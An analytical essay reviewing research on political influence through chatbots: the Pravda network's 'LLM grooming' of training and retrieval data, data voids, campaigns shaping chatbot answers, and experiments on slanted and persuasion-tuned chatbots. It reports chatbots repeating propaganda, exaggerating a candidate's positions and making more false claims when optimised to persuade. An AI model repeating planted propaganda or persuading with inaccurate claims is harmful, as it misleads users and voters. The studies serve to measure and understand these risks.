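The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) links this finding to an earlier report by the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, which argued that the network's main audience was AI systems. Targeting AI systems in this way became known as "LLM grooming". The sites can also reach chatbots indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles and user-written notes on X that cited the sites.

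*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a peer-reviewed audit, found that chatbots supported false claims much less often than NewsGuard had reported. The researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, four times each from Britain and Switzerland, for 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support the claim. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for including in its count some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

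Almost all the Pravda citations came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers therefore blame data voids, which are topics with so little reliable material that a few sources dominate search results. They argue that if grooming worked, Pravda citations would appear for many kinds of prompt.

This doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation. A network that relies on chatbots retrieving its pages should succeed most where few other sources cover the topic, whether or not it chose the topic for that reason. An invented event, such as the capture of a village, also creates its own data void, because reputable newspapers don't report it. In Lawfare, NewsGuard's Sadeghi argued that false stories can exploit such voids once fringe sites have repeated them widely, and that some networks aim for this. The audit is good evidence that these networks rarely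 affect answers on well-covered subjects, but it can't show what they intended on other subjects.

Web search has probably made it easier to influence chatbots' answers with political material written for them. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that chatbots refused 31% of NewsGuard's questions about false news claims in August 2024 and none a year later, while the share of answers repeating a false claim rose to 35%. Real-time search let chatbots answer questions about recent events, including with material from propaganda sites, although other changes to the products may have contributed.

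*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a later test of a different Russian source, a fake human rights group called the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The British think tank Demos put 50 of the group's claims to five models in English, German and French. In 16.6% of answers, the model endorsed the group's material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, it discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and in 52% it rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Several of the models were small or old, and OpenAI said its model in the test was retired and had been available only to developers.

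### Candidates and their profiles

Data voids also affect small elections, where a candidate may only want chatbots' answers to reflect that the race exists. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes CampSight, a system that Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits candidates, uses to track what chatbots say about them. When CampSight queried chatbots about a transit board election in the Denver area, their answers expressed doubt that the office was real. A candidate in that race posted a profile on Ballotpedia, a reference site about elections, and got his opponents listed too so that the site would show the race.

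Unlike the Israeli and Russian efforts, this one gave voters basic information about every candidate. A campaign could use the same approach to promote a favourable version of its own record, and consultants told Marketplace that candidates increasingly ask for help with what chatbots say about them. Jordan Haines, Run for Something's technology chief, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over those answers. That is plausible for a race with almost no coverage, but less so for a well-known senator, whose profile has to compete with thousands of news reports. Marketplace gives no measurements of chatbots' answers before and after a candidate changed their online material.

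### Two tests that seem to disagree

The NPR test and the GDI test both come from 2026, and their main results sound like opposites.

| | NPR and NewsGuard | GDI |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, all fact-checked by NewsGuard | Contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims with little or no mainstream coverage |
| Systems | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large |
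| Answers | 180 | 128 from each model |
| Main result | About 75% debunked the claim | About 70% repeated the claim |

NPR and GDI got different results partly because they scored answers differently. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. It counted all other answers as failures. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the model later questioned or contradicted it. GDI's percentages look different when recalculated as shares of all 128 answers, particularly for Claude.

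| What the model did with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat it | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judgment | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

About 72% of Claude's answers either left the claim out or questioned it. That is close to NPR's figure for debunks, but the two figures aren't equivalent. When asked about Volnoye, Claude began with the Russian defence ministry's announcement and then warned that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI credits Claude with adding that context, but NPR would probably have called the answer muddled because it didn't open with an accurate reply.

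Data voids, topics on which reliable sources are scarce, may explain some of the remaining difference between the two tests. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that his working paper found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, and the 2025 audit found Pravda citations mainly on obscure questions. The stories NPR tested had been fact-checked, while GDI chose topics for their lack of coverage. But this explanation is hard to test, because GDI's main results include no well-covered topics for comparison and Claude is the only system in both tests. Mistral's higher rate of claims presented as true is partly a difference between models.

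A model's performance can change within months. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) found in *Anthropic's AI Chatbot Is Leaning More on Russian and Iranian Propaganda Sources* that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 15% of its answers to typical users' questions, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such media 4% of the time. To isolate the effect of data voids, researchers would have to test the same models in the same week on similar claims with and without reliable coverage. They could also publish a fact-check of a neglected claim and ask the models about it again.

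NPR's comparison with ordinary search helps show how much chatbots add to a propagandist's reach. Chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than search results did, and they cited state-controlled or state-aligned media at similar rates. NPR counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false claim uncritically. AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the links, although Google's usually debunked the claim while Bing's usually failed to.

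### What happens when the chatbot knows the user's politics

None of these tests varied the user's stated politics, though some varied the wording or language of the question, which can give a chatbot a hint about the user. The tests measure how planted material affects a chatbot that knows little or nothing about the user, while premise 3 is about what happens to that effect once the chatbot adapts to the user.

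*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found content attributed to the Russian state in just over 10% of chatbots' answers to neutral questions and almost a quarter of their answers to questions designed to elicit pro-Russian views. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. They attribute the difference mainly to the sources available in each language, so it does not isolate adaptation to the user. The Russian result does not isolate it either, because a leading question may also change an answer through its premise, as in the experiments on loaded premises.

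They do suggest that retrieval could complicate the earlier formula, in which a campaign moves the baseline equally for everyone. Suppose a planted page about immigration appears in 24% of answers to users who already agree with it and 10% of answers to others. If the page shifts the chatbot's stated position by 10 points whenever it appears, the average shift is 2.4 points for the first group and 1 point for the second, before the chatbot adapts its conclusion. The page would still affect answers, but mostly for people who already agreed with it. If a chatbot instead searched for opposing evidence when it recognised a user's politics, the page would appear more often for people who disagreed with it.

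To test this, researchers could vary the user's politics, as they could when testing for a political lean from training, and make the planted page available in only half of the runs. They would need to score the position each answer takes as well as its accuracy, because campaigns such as Israel's aim to change how a chatbot frames an issue. No such experiment seems to have been published.

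## Whether slanted answers move people when no one asked for persuasion

A campaign that gets its message into a chatbot's answers gains nothing unless those answers change what people think. Premise 4 of the futility argument is that they won't, because a message tailored to the user leaves the user's view unchanged. In the simplest relevant experiments, people ask a politically slanted model for information, feedback or help with writing.

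The slant in these experiments comes either from a hidden instruction, such as telling the model to answer as a conservative would (a prompted slant), or from training alone (a latent slant). An operator can make a prompted slant as strong as they like, so it may have effects that no ordinary chatbot would have. Only experiments on latent slant show how training alone affects users, and latent slant is what someone depends on when they publish articles in the hope that future models will learn from them.

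### Chatbots with an assigned side

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5-turbo without knowing that there were different versions. The researchers produced the slant by adding hidden text to every message, including instructions about the specific topic. This is closer to directed persuasion than an accidental lean would be, although the researchers presented the chatbot to participants only as a source of help.

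In the first task, participants gave their opinion on two obscure subjects, chatted about each, and gave their opinion again on a seven-point scale. Conservatives tend to support one of the subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, and liberals tend to support the other, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. The table shows the effect of each slanted chatbot compared with the neutral one. Positive numbers are conservative shifts, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

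| Subject and participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative-supported, Democrats | −0.85* | 0.98* |
| Conservative-supported, Republicans | −0.79* | 0.19 |
| Liberal-supported, Democrats | 0.01 | 1.44* |
| Liberal-supported, Republicans | 0.20 | 1.42* |

These numbers are regression coefficients, not points on the opinion scale. A coefficient of 0.98 means the odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high as with the neutral chatbot, and 1.44 means they were about 4.2 times as high.

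Fisher and colleagues attribute the results near zero to ceiling effects. Republicans may already have agreed with the conservative chatbot on conservative-supported subjects, so they had little room to move. On liberal-supported subjects, the neutral chatbot moved both parties in a liberal direction, so the liberal version had little to add. That shift could reflect a latent slant in GPT-3.5, or people may have liked the Lacey Act once they knew what it was. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

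The second task asked participants to act as a mayor and divide money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed the chatbot their first plan, discussed its feedback and submitted a final plan. On average, Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. These figures compare each person's first and final plans, without subtracting the neutral group's change. Some other changes, such as the 3.0 points that Democrats using the conservative version added to public safety, were not significantly different from the change in the neutral group.

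In the first task, about 81% of opening messages asked what the subject was, and only about 6% of participants' queries sought the model's opinion. In the budget task, 48% of participants asked for its opinion. The slant had an effect in both tasks, so a chatbot can influence users without being asked for its opinion.

The budget conversations also suggest that the influence worked through emphasis. The three versions used similar persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but the conservative version talked more about security and the liberal version more about fairness. A test for manipulative wording alone would probably have missed this difference.

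### Writing assistants and warnings

A model can also influence someone who is writing down their own opinion. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one answer were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

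A larger study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, extended this to political issues. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote without help, while others received suggestions from a model that the researchers had instructed to favour one side. When one participant typed "In my view," the model suggested text saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

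Afterwards, everyone rated their position from 1 to 5. People who had seen the slanted suggestions were almost half a point closer to the assistant's side than people who had not, which would be roughly 12 points on a 0–100 scale. The shift also appeared among participants who had accepted none of the suggestions, so it did not depend on using the assistant's words in the essay. But people who reject every suggestion may differ from those who accept some, and a comparison between those two groups would not be randomised.

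UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, a news report based on the dpa agency's coverage, adds that the suggestions had more effect than similar points in static text. This may be because a suggestion arrives while the writer is still deciding what to say. The assistant took a left-wing position on the death penalty and genetically modified food, and a right-wing one on fracking and on voting rights for people with felony convictions. Opinions moved towards the assistant's position whether it was left-wing or right-wing. The experiments tested autocomplete, although the report's opening sentence refers to chatbots, and people may respond differently to a full answer to a question.

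About three-quarters of the participants who received AI suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Telling some people about the slant before they wrote and others afterwards did not reduce the shift. A general disclaimer about checking important information, similar to the one in ChatGPT, didn't reduce it either. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, one of the researchers, told Science News that he now uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

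The chatbot experiment gives weaker evidence on the same point. Fisher and colleagues found that 54% of participants who used a slanted version recognised that it was biased, and there was no significant difference between their shifts and those of participants who hadn't noticed. But the researchers didn't control who noticed the bias. People noticed it during or after the conversation, so those who had already moved towards the chatbot's view might have been less inclined to call it biased, which would distort the comparison. The groups were also small. Awareness may matter more when a model openly argues a case, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot told to persuade had less effect on people who thought it was biased.

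### A lean that no one added

To study latent slant, researchers have to leave the model's politics unaltered and compare its answers with another source. An earlier study, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter and colleagues, 2024), examined models' political leanings and their influence on voters. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) used Wikipedia as the comparison. The researchers chose two events that most Americans know little about: the Seattle general strike of 1919, in which 65,000 people stopped work, and student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Each of the 1,912 participants, selected to resemble the US population in several respects, read a summary of both.

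One group read text from Wikipedia. Another read summaries that GPT-4o had written as "a historian and teacher", with no political instruction. A third group read GPT-4o summaries with a liberal framing, and a fourth read summaries with a conservative one. The researchers produced these framings by giving the model a set of opinions from survey data, and they kept all the summaries factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

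| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinion by a tenth of a point, or about 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale. The paper overstates this by describing it as a shift from a moderate stance to one leaning towards somewhat liberal. The default summaries had no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analysed separately, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect. The effect may be real but too small to detect in a third of the sample, or the full-sample result may be due to chance.

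People who read GPT-4o's account ended up slightly more liberal than people who read Wikipedia's, but the study had no group that read nothing. If Wikipedia's text had moved readers in a conservative direction, a neutral summary would have looked liberal beside it. A lean in the model is the more likely explanation, because Shu and colleagues report that GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots. It did so even without the instruction to act as a historian.

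Aldahoul and colleagues tested latent slant on familiar issues and in conversation. They had already measured where 43 models stood on each topic, so they could choose the models that were furthest apart on it. For immigration, GLM 5 Turbo and Claude 4.5 Haiku represented the conservative end, and Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 120B the liberal end. The 1,523 participants, also from Prolific, each considered proposals on immigration, gun control, policing and taxes. For each proposal, the researchers assigned them at random to one of these conditions:

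- a conservative-leaning or liberal-leaning model that had instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally;
- a model from the same selection with instructions to argue for the conservative or the liberal side;
- another model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with instructions to present both sides;
- no conversation.

Those who had a conversation spent three minutes with the model. Everyone then said whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

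The models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect. Participants were 0.2 percentage points less likely to end up on the model's side, with an uncertainty interval of about −2 to +1.5 points by a rough conversion. Before collecting the data, the researchers registered the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, about 4 points on the same conversion, and the result rules out an effect that large. Instructing the models to argue a side raised the likelihood of participants ending up on that side by 10.6 points.

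The paper also reports an average effect of 3.5 points across all the leaning models, which it describes as at least as large as the effect of professional campaign advertising. That average covers both conversations in which the model was instructed to argue and conversations in which it was not. The instructed conversations account for the entire effect, so the average depends on their share of the total.

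"Conservative-leaning" is a relative term in this experiment, because nearly all the positions the researchers measured were to the left of strong Republicans' positions. If the models at both ends had pushed people to the left, comparing the two groups with each other could have missed it. But there was no sign of a shared push either, because neither group differed from the participants who had a balanced conversation or none.

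The models may have had no effect because they expressed little of their political lean in conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues measured that lean by telling each model to pretend to be an American voter and answer policy questions with a single word. In a separate test, they took about 1,000 real political conversations with older GPT models and put the users' opening questions to five newer models. Three judging models classed 64–80% of the newer models' answers as neutral. The judges often disagreed, but the result suggests that a model with a clear position on a questionnaire may give users a fairly balanced answer.

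The two tests of latent slant may therefore be compatible. Summarizing history requires selecting and describing events, so slant can affect every sentence, while a question about a gun law can be answered with a list of arguments on each side. Readers also knew little about the Seattle strike and probably had settled views on guns. The type of question matters too, because a shift in opinion changes a vote only if it moves someone across the line between support and opposition. If opinions followed a bell curve centred on that line, a shift of 0.14 standard deviations would move five or six people in a hundred to the other side, and the policy experiment should have detected that. On issues where most people are far from the line, the same shift would change fewer votes.

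Aldahoul and colleagues compared three families of models before and after post-training. On questions from two national surveys, the models were mostly near the political centre after pretraining and close to strong Democrats after post-training. If that holds for the large commercial models, the latent slant in these experiments comes mainly from the developers, so the experiments are weak evidence of how far an outsider's articles could shift anyone's views.

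### People who already disagreed

A campaign usually wants to reach people on the other side, so it matters whether they move as much as those who already agree. If everyone closes the same fraction of the gap between their own view and the chatbot's, as the arithmetic in the first section assumes, opponents would move furthest because they start further away.

Fisher and colleagues' results partly fit that assumption. Democrats moved towards the conservative chatbot on both kinds of subject, and Republicans moved towards the liberal one on subjects that conservatives usually support. Fisher and colleagues write in their discussion that people shifted even more strongly with a chatbot that shared their politics. But the chatbot had no significant effect when it, the participant and the subject's usual supporters were all on the same side. Party membership is also a poor guide to what someone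 thinks of covenant marriage, so some of the "opponents" may not have disagreed with the chatbot.

In the history experiment, the liberal framing moved conservatives (0.19 points on the five-point scale) about as much as liberals (0.21). The conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives (0.17). Liberal readers may have resisted it, or, as Shu and colleagues suggest, GPT-4o may write less convincingly when an instruction goes against its own lean. Testing a second set of conservative summaries, written by people, could have helped separate these explanations.

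On guns, immigration, policing and taxes, a model's effect on participants' views was about 6 percentage points smaller when the model took the side opposed to their party. Aldahoul and colleagues had predicted no difference, and their pilot study had shown a difference in the opposite direction, so they say the result needs replication. People may resist more on issues where they know their own party's position, as most Democrats do on gun control but few do on the Lacey Act.

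In the earlier arithmetic, this would make *p*, the fraction of the gap that a conversation closes, smaller for opponents on well-known issues. A latent slant that nudges people's views on obscure questions might then barely change the views that decide how they vote.

### What the participants were paid to do

All of these experiments measured opinions soon after people chatted, read or wrote. The three whose papers describe the procedure in detail did not contact participants again. Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history study, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects are modest but could compound for someone who often asks chatbots for facts. The effects could also fade between conversations, as Aldahoul and colleagues expect after a single chat.

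Payment also gave participants a reason to continue. Fisher and colleagues required at least three messages in each task, and the policy experiment made people wait out a three-minute timer, though in 391 cases they sent nothing. Someone at home who dislikes a chatbot's answer can close the window after one sentence. But people who look up an issue for their own reasons may pay more attention than people filling in a survey, so the laboratory results could be too high or too low.

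Influence is easier to detect on unfamiliar subjects, because people know few facts that could counter the model's. The covenant marriage and Seattle strike results are therefore limited evidence about immigration or abortion. But models instructed to take a side also moved opinion on the death penalty and gun control, which are well known, so this is less of a concern for prompted slant in general.

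### When the slant stays fixed

Premise 4 concerns a message that the chatbot has fitted to the user, but most of these experiments prevented the model from changing sides. Everyone in a given group read the same history summaries. The writing assistant opposed the death penalty for every user. The slanted chatbots had instructions about each subject, and although some participants argued with them, most asked for information. In the earlier formula, *a* was therefore zero or close to it. The experiments show how far people move when the chatbot barely adapts its position to them, and they leave the premise largely untested.

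They do give a rough value for *p*. Suppose people who write about the death penalty start at an average of 3 on the five-point scale, and the assistant argues for 5. A shift of just under half a point would then close just under a quarter of the gap. These starting values are invented, and *p* may change when a message suits its reader.

The lean had no effect only in the natural conversations about policy, which were also the only condition in which models with a lean were free to adapt to the user. This may simply be because the lean seldom appeared, as the neutral answers in the separate test suggest. A defender of the futility argument could instead take the result as support, but the participants had not told the model their position beforehand, so it could adapt only to what they revealed within three minutes.

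Researchers could check this by scoring the transcripts. For each conversation, they would record whether the model expressed its measured lean at the start, whether it moved towards the participant's views, and how the participant then voted. If the lean appeared and then faded, adaptation would be the likely reason for the null result. If the lean persisted and people's votes still didn't shift, the latent slant was unpersuasive. To test premise 4 itself, researchers would also have to give some people a message tailored to their views and others a standard version of the same argument.

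## Whether adapting the message weakens or strengthens persuasion

Premise 4 is the claim that a message fitted to the user leaves the user's view unchanged. It covers both framing adaptation, where a chatbot changes only its arguments to suit the user, and position adaptation, where it changes its conclusion too. Experiments on directed persuasion are a good test of framing adaptation, because a chatbot told to persuade someone keeps its conclusion fixed but can change its arguments. Far fewer experiments have studied position adaptation.

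### Elections in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments held before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100, named an issue that mattered to them and explained why. A chatbot then argued for one of the candidates. In the standard version, the researchers gave the chatbot the participant's rating, intended vote, likelihood of voting and chosen issue, and instructed it to acknowledge the participant's views before making a polite, factual case.

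In one published example, a participant feared that Democrats wanted open borders. The pro-Harris chatbot called this a common worry, then described Kamala Harris's support for border technology and legal routes into the country. It tried to change the participant's vote by presenting Harris as closer to their existing views on immigration. A chatbot can therefore go along with a user's view on one question to change their view on another. Tailoring a message this way can also lead a chatbot to exaggerate. When another participant wanted term limits for Supreme Court judges, the pro-Trump chatbot suggested that Trump might be open to such reforms, while conceding that he had not endorsed them.

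Americans who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. The gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. These figures compare two chatbots arguing for opposing sides, with no neutral group, so if both were equally persuasive, each moved people by about half the gap. AFP's figure of almost 4 points covers only Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot.

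A smaller experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs, did include a neutral group, whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. Compared with that group, strong opponents of legalisation moved 14.8 points towards voting yes, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points towards voting no. Votes on a ballot question, which involves no candidate, may be easier to shift than votes for president. The samples were also small, with 99 opponents and 209 supporters.

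According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so secrecy can't explain the results. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. In the American experiment, the share of people who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher with the pro-Harris chatbot than with the pro-Trump one, though this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either chatbot.

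Lin and colleagues questioned the American participants again more than a month later. They compared each person's change from their original rating immediately after the conversation with the change at follow-up, and estimated that about a third of the initial change remained. If everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original view, the share would be about a quarter. Measuring each person's change has more statistical power than comparing the two groups, but it also counts people who changed their minds for reasons unrelated to which side the chatbot took. Comparing the groups directly gave a similar estimate, 26% of the original gap, but it was not statistically significant.

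Lin and colleagues also tested chatbots that had to avoid facts. This cut the gap from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. The instructions also ruled out reasoning and counterevidence, so the result shows the value of argument in general, not only of facts.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of directed persuasion, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so the results measure the full effect of the conversations on attitudes. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale.

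A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's views 2.9 points more than a 200-word message from it, which moved them 6.1 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Training for persuasion mattered more than the size of the model. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in pretraining adds about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, though they were probably the same size and had different post-training. The researchers also used 56,283 conversations to train a scoring model that predicted how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open models and made the smaller one about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.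 A campaign with a modest budget could therefore build a highly persuasive chatbot without a leading developer's permission.

The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence shifted views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws on the listener's experiences, both did worse than the bare instruction. Both methods depend on fitting the message to the person, so their weaker results are relevant to premise 4, although a model may simply carry them out badly.

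Prompts that led to more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of additional shift. The researchers didn't vary the number of claims on its own, so other features of those conversations may have contributed. But the pattern held across prompts and training methods, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions.

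The same methods made the chatbots less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since a model told to fabricate information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models probably make more mistakes when they have to produce many claims quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most effective model, prompt, training and personalisation would move people by 15.9 points on average, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

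Vargiu and Nai report that, in the election experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, in every country and with every model.

### Skilled human persuaders

Good human persuaders adjust to their listener, so comparing chatbots with experts might show what chatbots lack. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared recent models with several groups of people on ten British policy questions. One group was made up of elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the questions, prepared for about eight hours on average and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

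| Human persuaders | Attitude shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

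The AI wrote almost 300 words and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. People who talked to the slower AI also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, and these ratings fell more than their ratings for feeling understood.

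The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the humans because it supplied more information, not because it understood people better. The human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or open questions in 71% of their conversations, and these were no more persuasive than the conversations in which they relied mainly on facts. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, so this comparison isn't randomised.

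Text chat favours fast writers, and a debater or canvasser might do better face to face. The AI's lead also extended from opinions to donations. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

Most of the change in opinion later disappeared. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The *Science* study found that more than a third of the effect remained after one month. The studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that opinions keep moving back toward where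 they started after the first month.

### Adding facts about the listener

All the chatbots described so far could respond to what people typed, so their success doesn't show how much adapting the message to the listener contributed. Researchers can isolate that effect by giving only some chatbots information about the listener.

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues personalised their chatbots in several ways. Some chatbots received the participant's initial rating and written reasons, and others were also trained on personal data such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%, and no single method added more than 1 point. The unpersonalised chatbots could still read and respond to the participant's messages, so the 0.43 points measure only the value of knowing something about the person beforehand.

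In one version of the Polish election experiment, the chatbot received no information about the participant and was told not to adapt to the participant's concerns, questions or arguments. It could briefly acknowledge each message before returning to a general case for its candidate. The gap between the two sides' chatbots fell by 1.6 points, from 9.9 to 8.4, which was not statistically significant. The uncertainty interval for this change runs from a 6.0-point drop to a 2.9-point rise, so tailoring could have contributed a lot or nothing.

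One secondary result suggests that tailoring may help with turnout. Among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, the more liberal candidate, talking to the standard pro-Trzaskowski chatbot raised the likelihood of voting by 4.4 points compared with talking to the chatbot that backed his rival, Karol Nawrocki. This effect disappeared when the chatbot did not personalise its messages. Lin and colleagues found nothing similar among Nawrocki's supporters, so the result may be due to chance.

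Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, looked at single messages as well as conversations. In May 2024 they asked 1,862 Americans about immigration and another 1,819 about teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's position in one of four ways:

- a single general message;
- a single message tailored to the person's earlier survey answers;
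- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", which encouraged people to find their own reasons to change their minds.

All four moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation did clearly better than the single general message. The study could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, so it would probably have missed a gain of 0.43 points. Its result on tailoring is therefore compatible with the *Science* study's.

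The results on conversation are harder to reconcile, because conversation added 2.9 points or more in the *Science* study but had no clear benefit in this one. If conversation helps mainly by letting the model present more facts, its advantage would depend on how much information the model supplies in each format. GPT-4 in 2024 may have added little new information in its later turns. Neither study was designed to test this explanation.

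*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), often cited as evidence that personalisation is powerful, suggests that personal data helps an AI persuade but does not directly measure how much. In short debates where one side was more persuasive, GPT-4 with access to its opponent's demographic details beat human debaters about 64% of the time. GPT-4 without those details did not differ significantly from the human debaters. Both results compare GPT-4 with people rather than comparing its two versions with each other, and one result can be significant and the other not even when the true difference between the versions is small.

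| Experiment | What the AI knew or adapted to | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 707 issues, UK | Initial view and reasons, sometimes demographics | AI without this information | 0.43 points more |
| Election, Poland | Preferences, chosen issue and each reply | AI told not to adapt | 1.6 points more, not significant |
| Immigration and schools, US | Survey answers | One general message from AI | No clear gain |
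| Short debates | Demographics | Human debaters | AI with the data more persuasive |

The first three rows compare AI with AI, and none shows a large gain from tailoring. The debates produced the most striking figure but used a different comparison group. They also gave the model demographic details, whereas some versions of the other experiments gave it the person's own reasons, which one would expect to be more useful.

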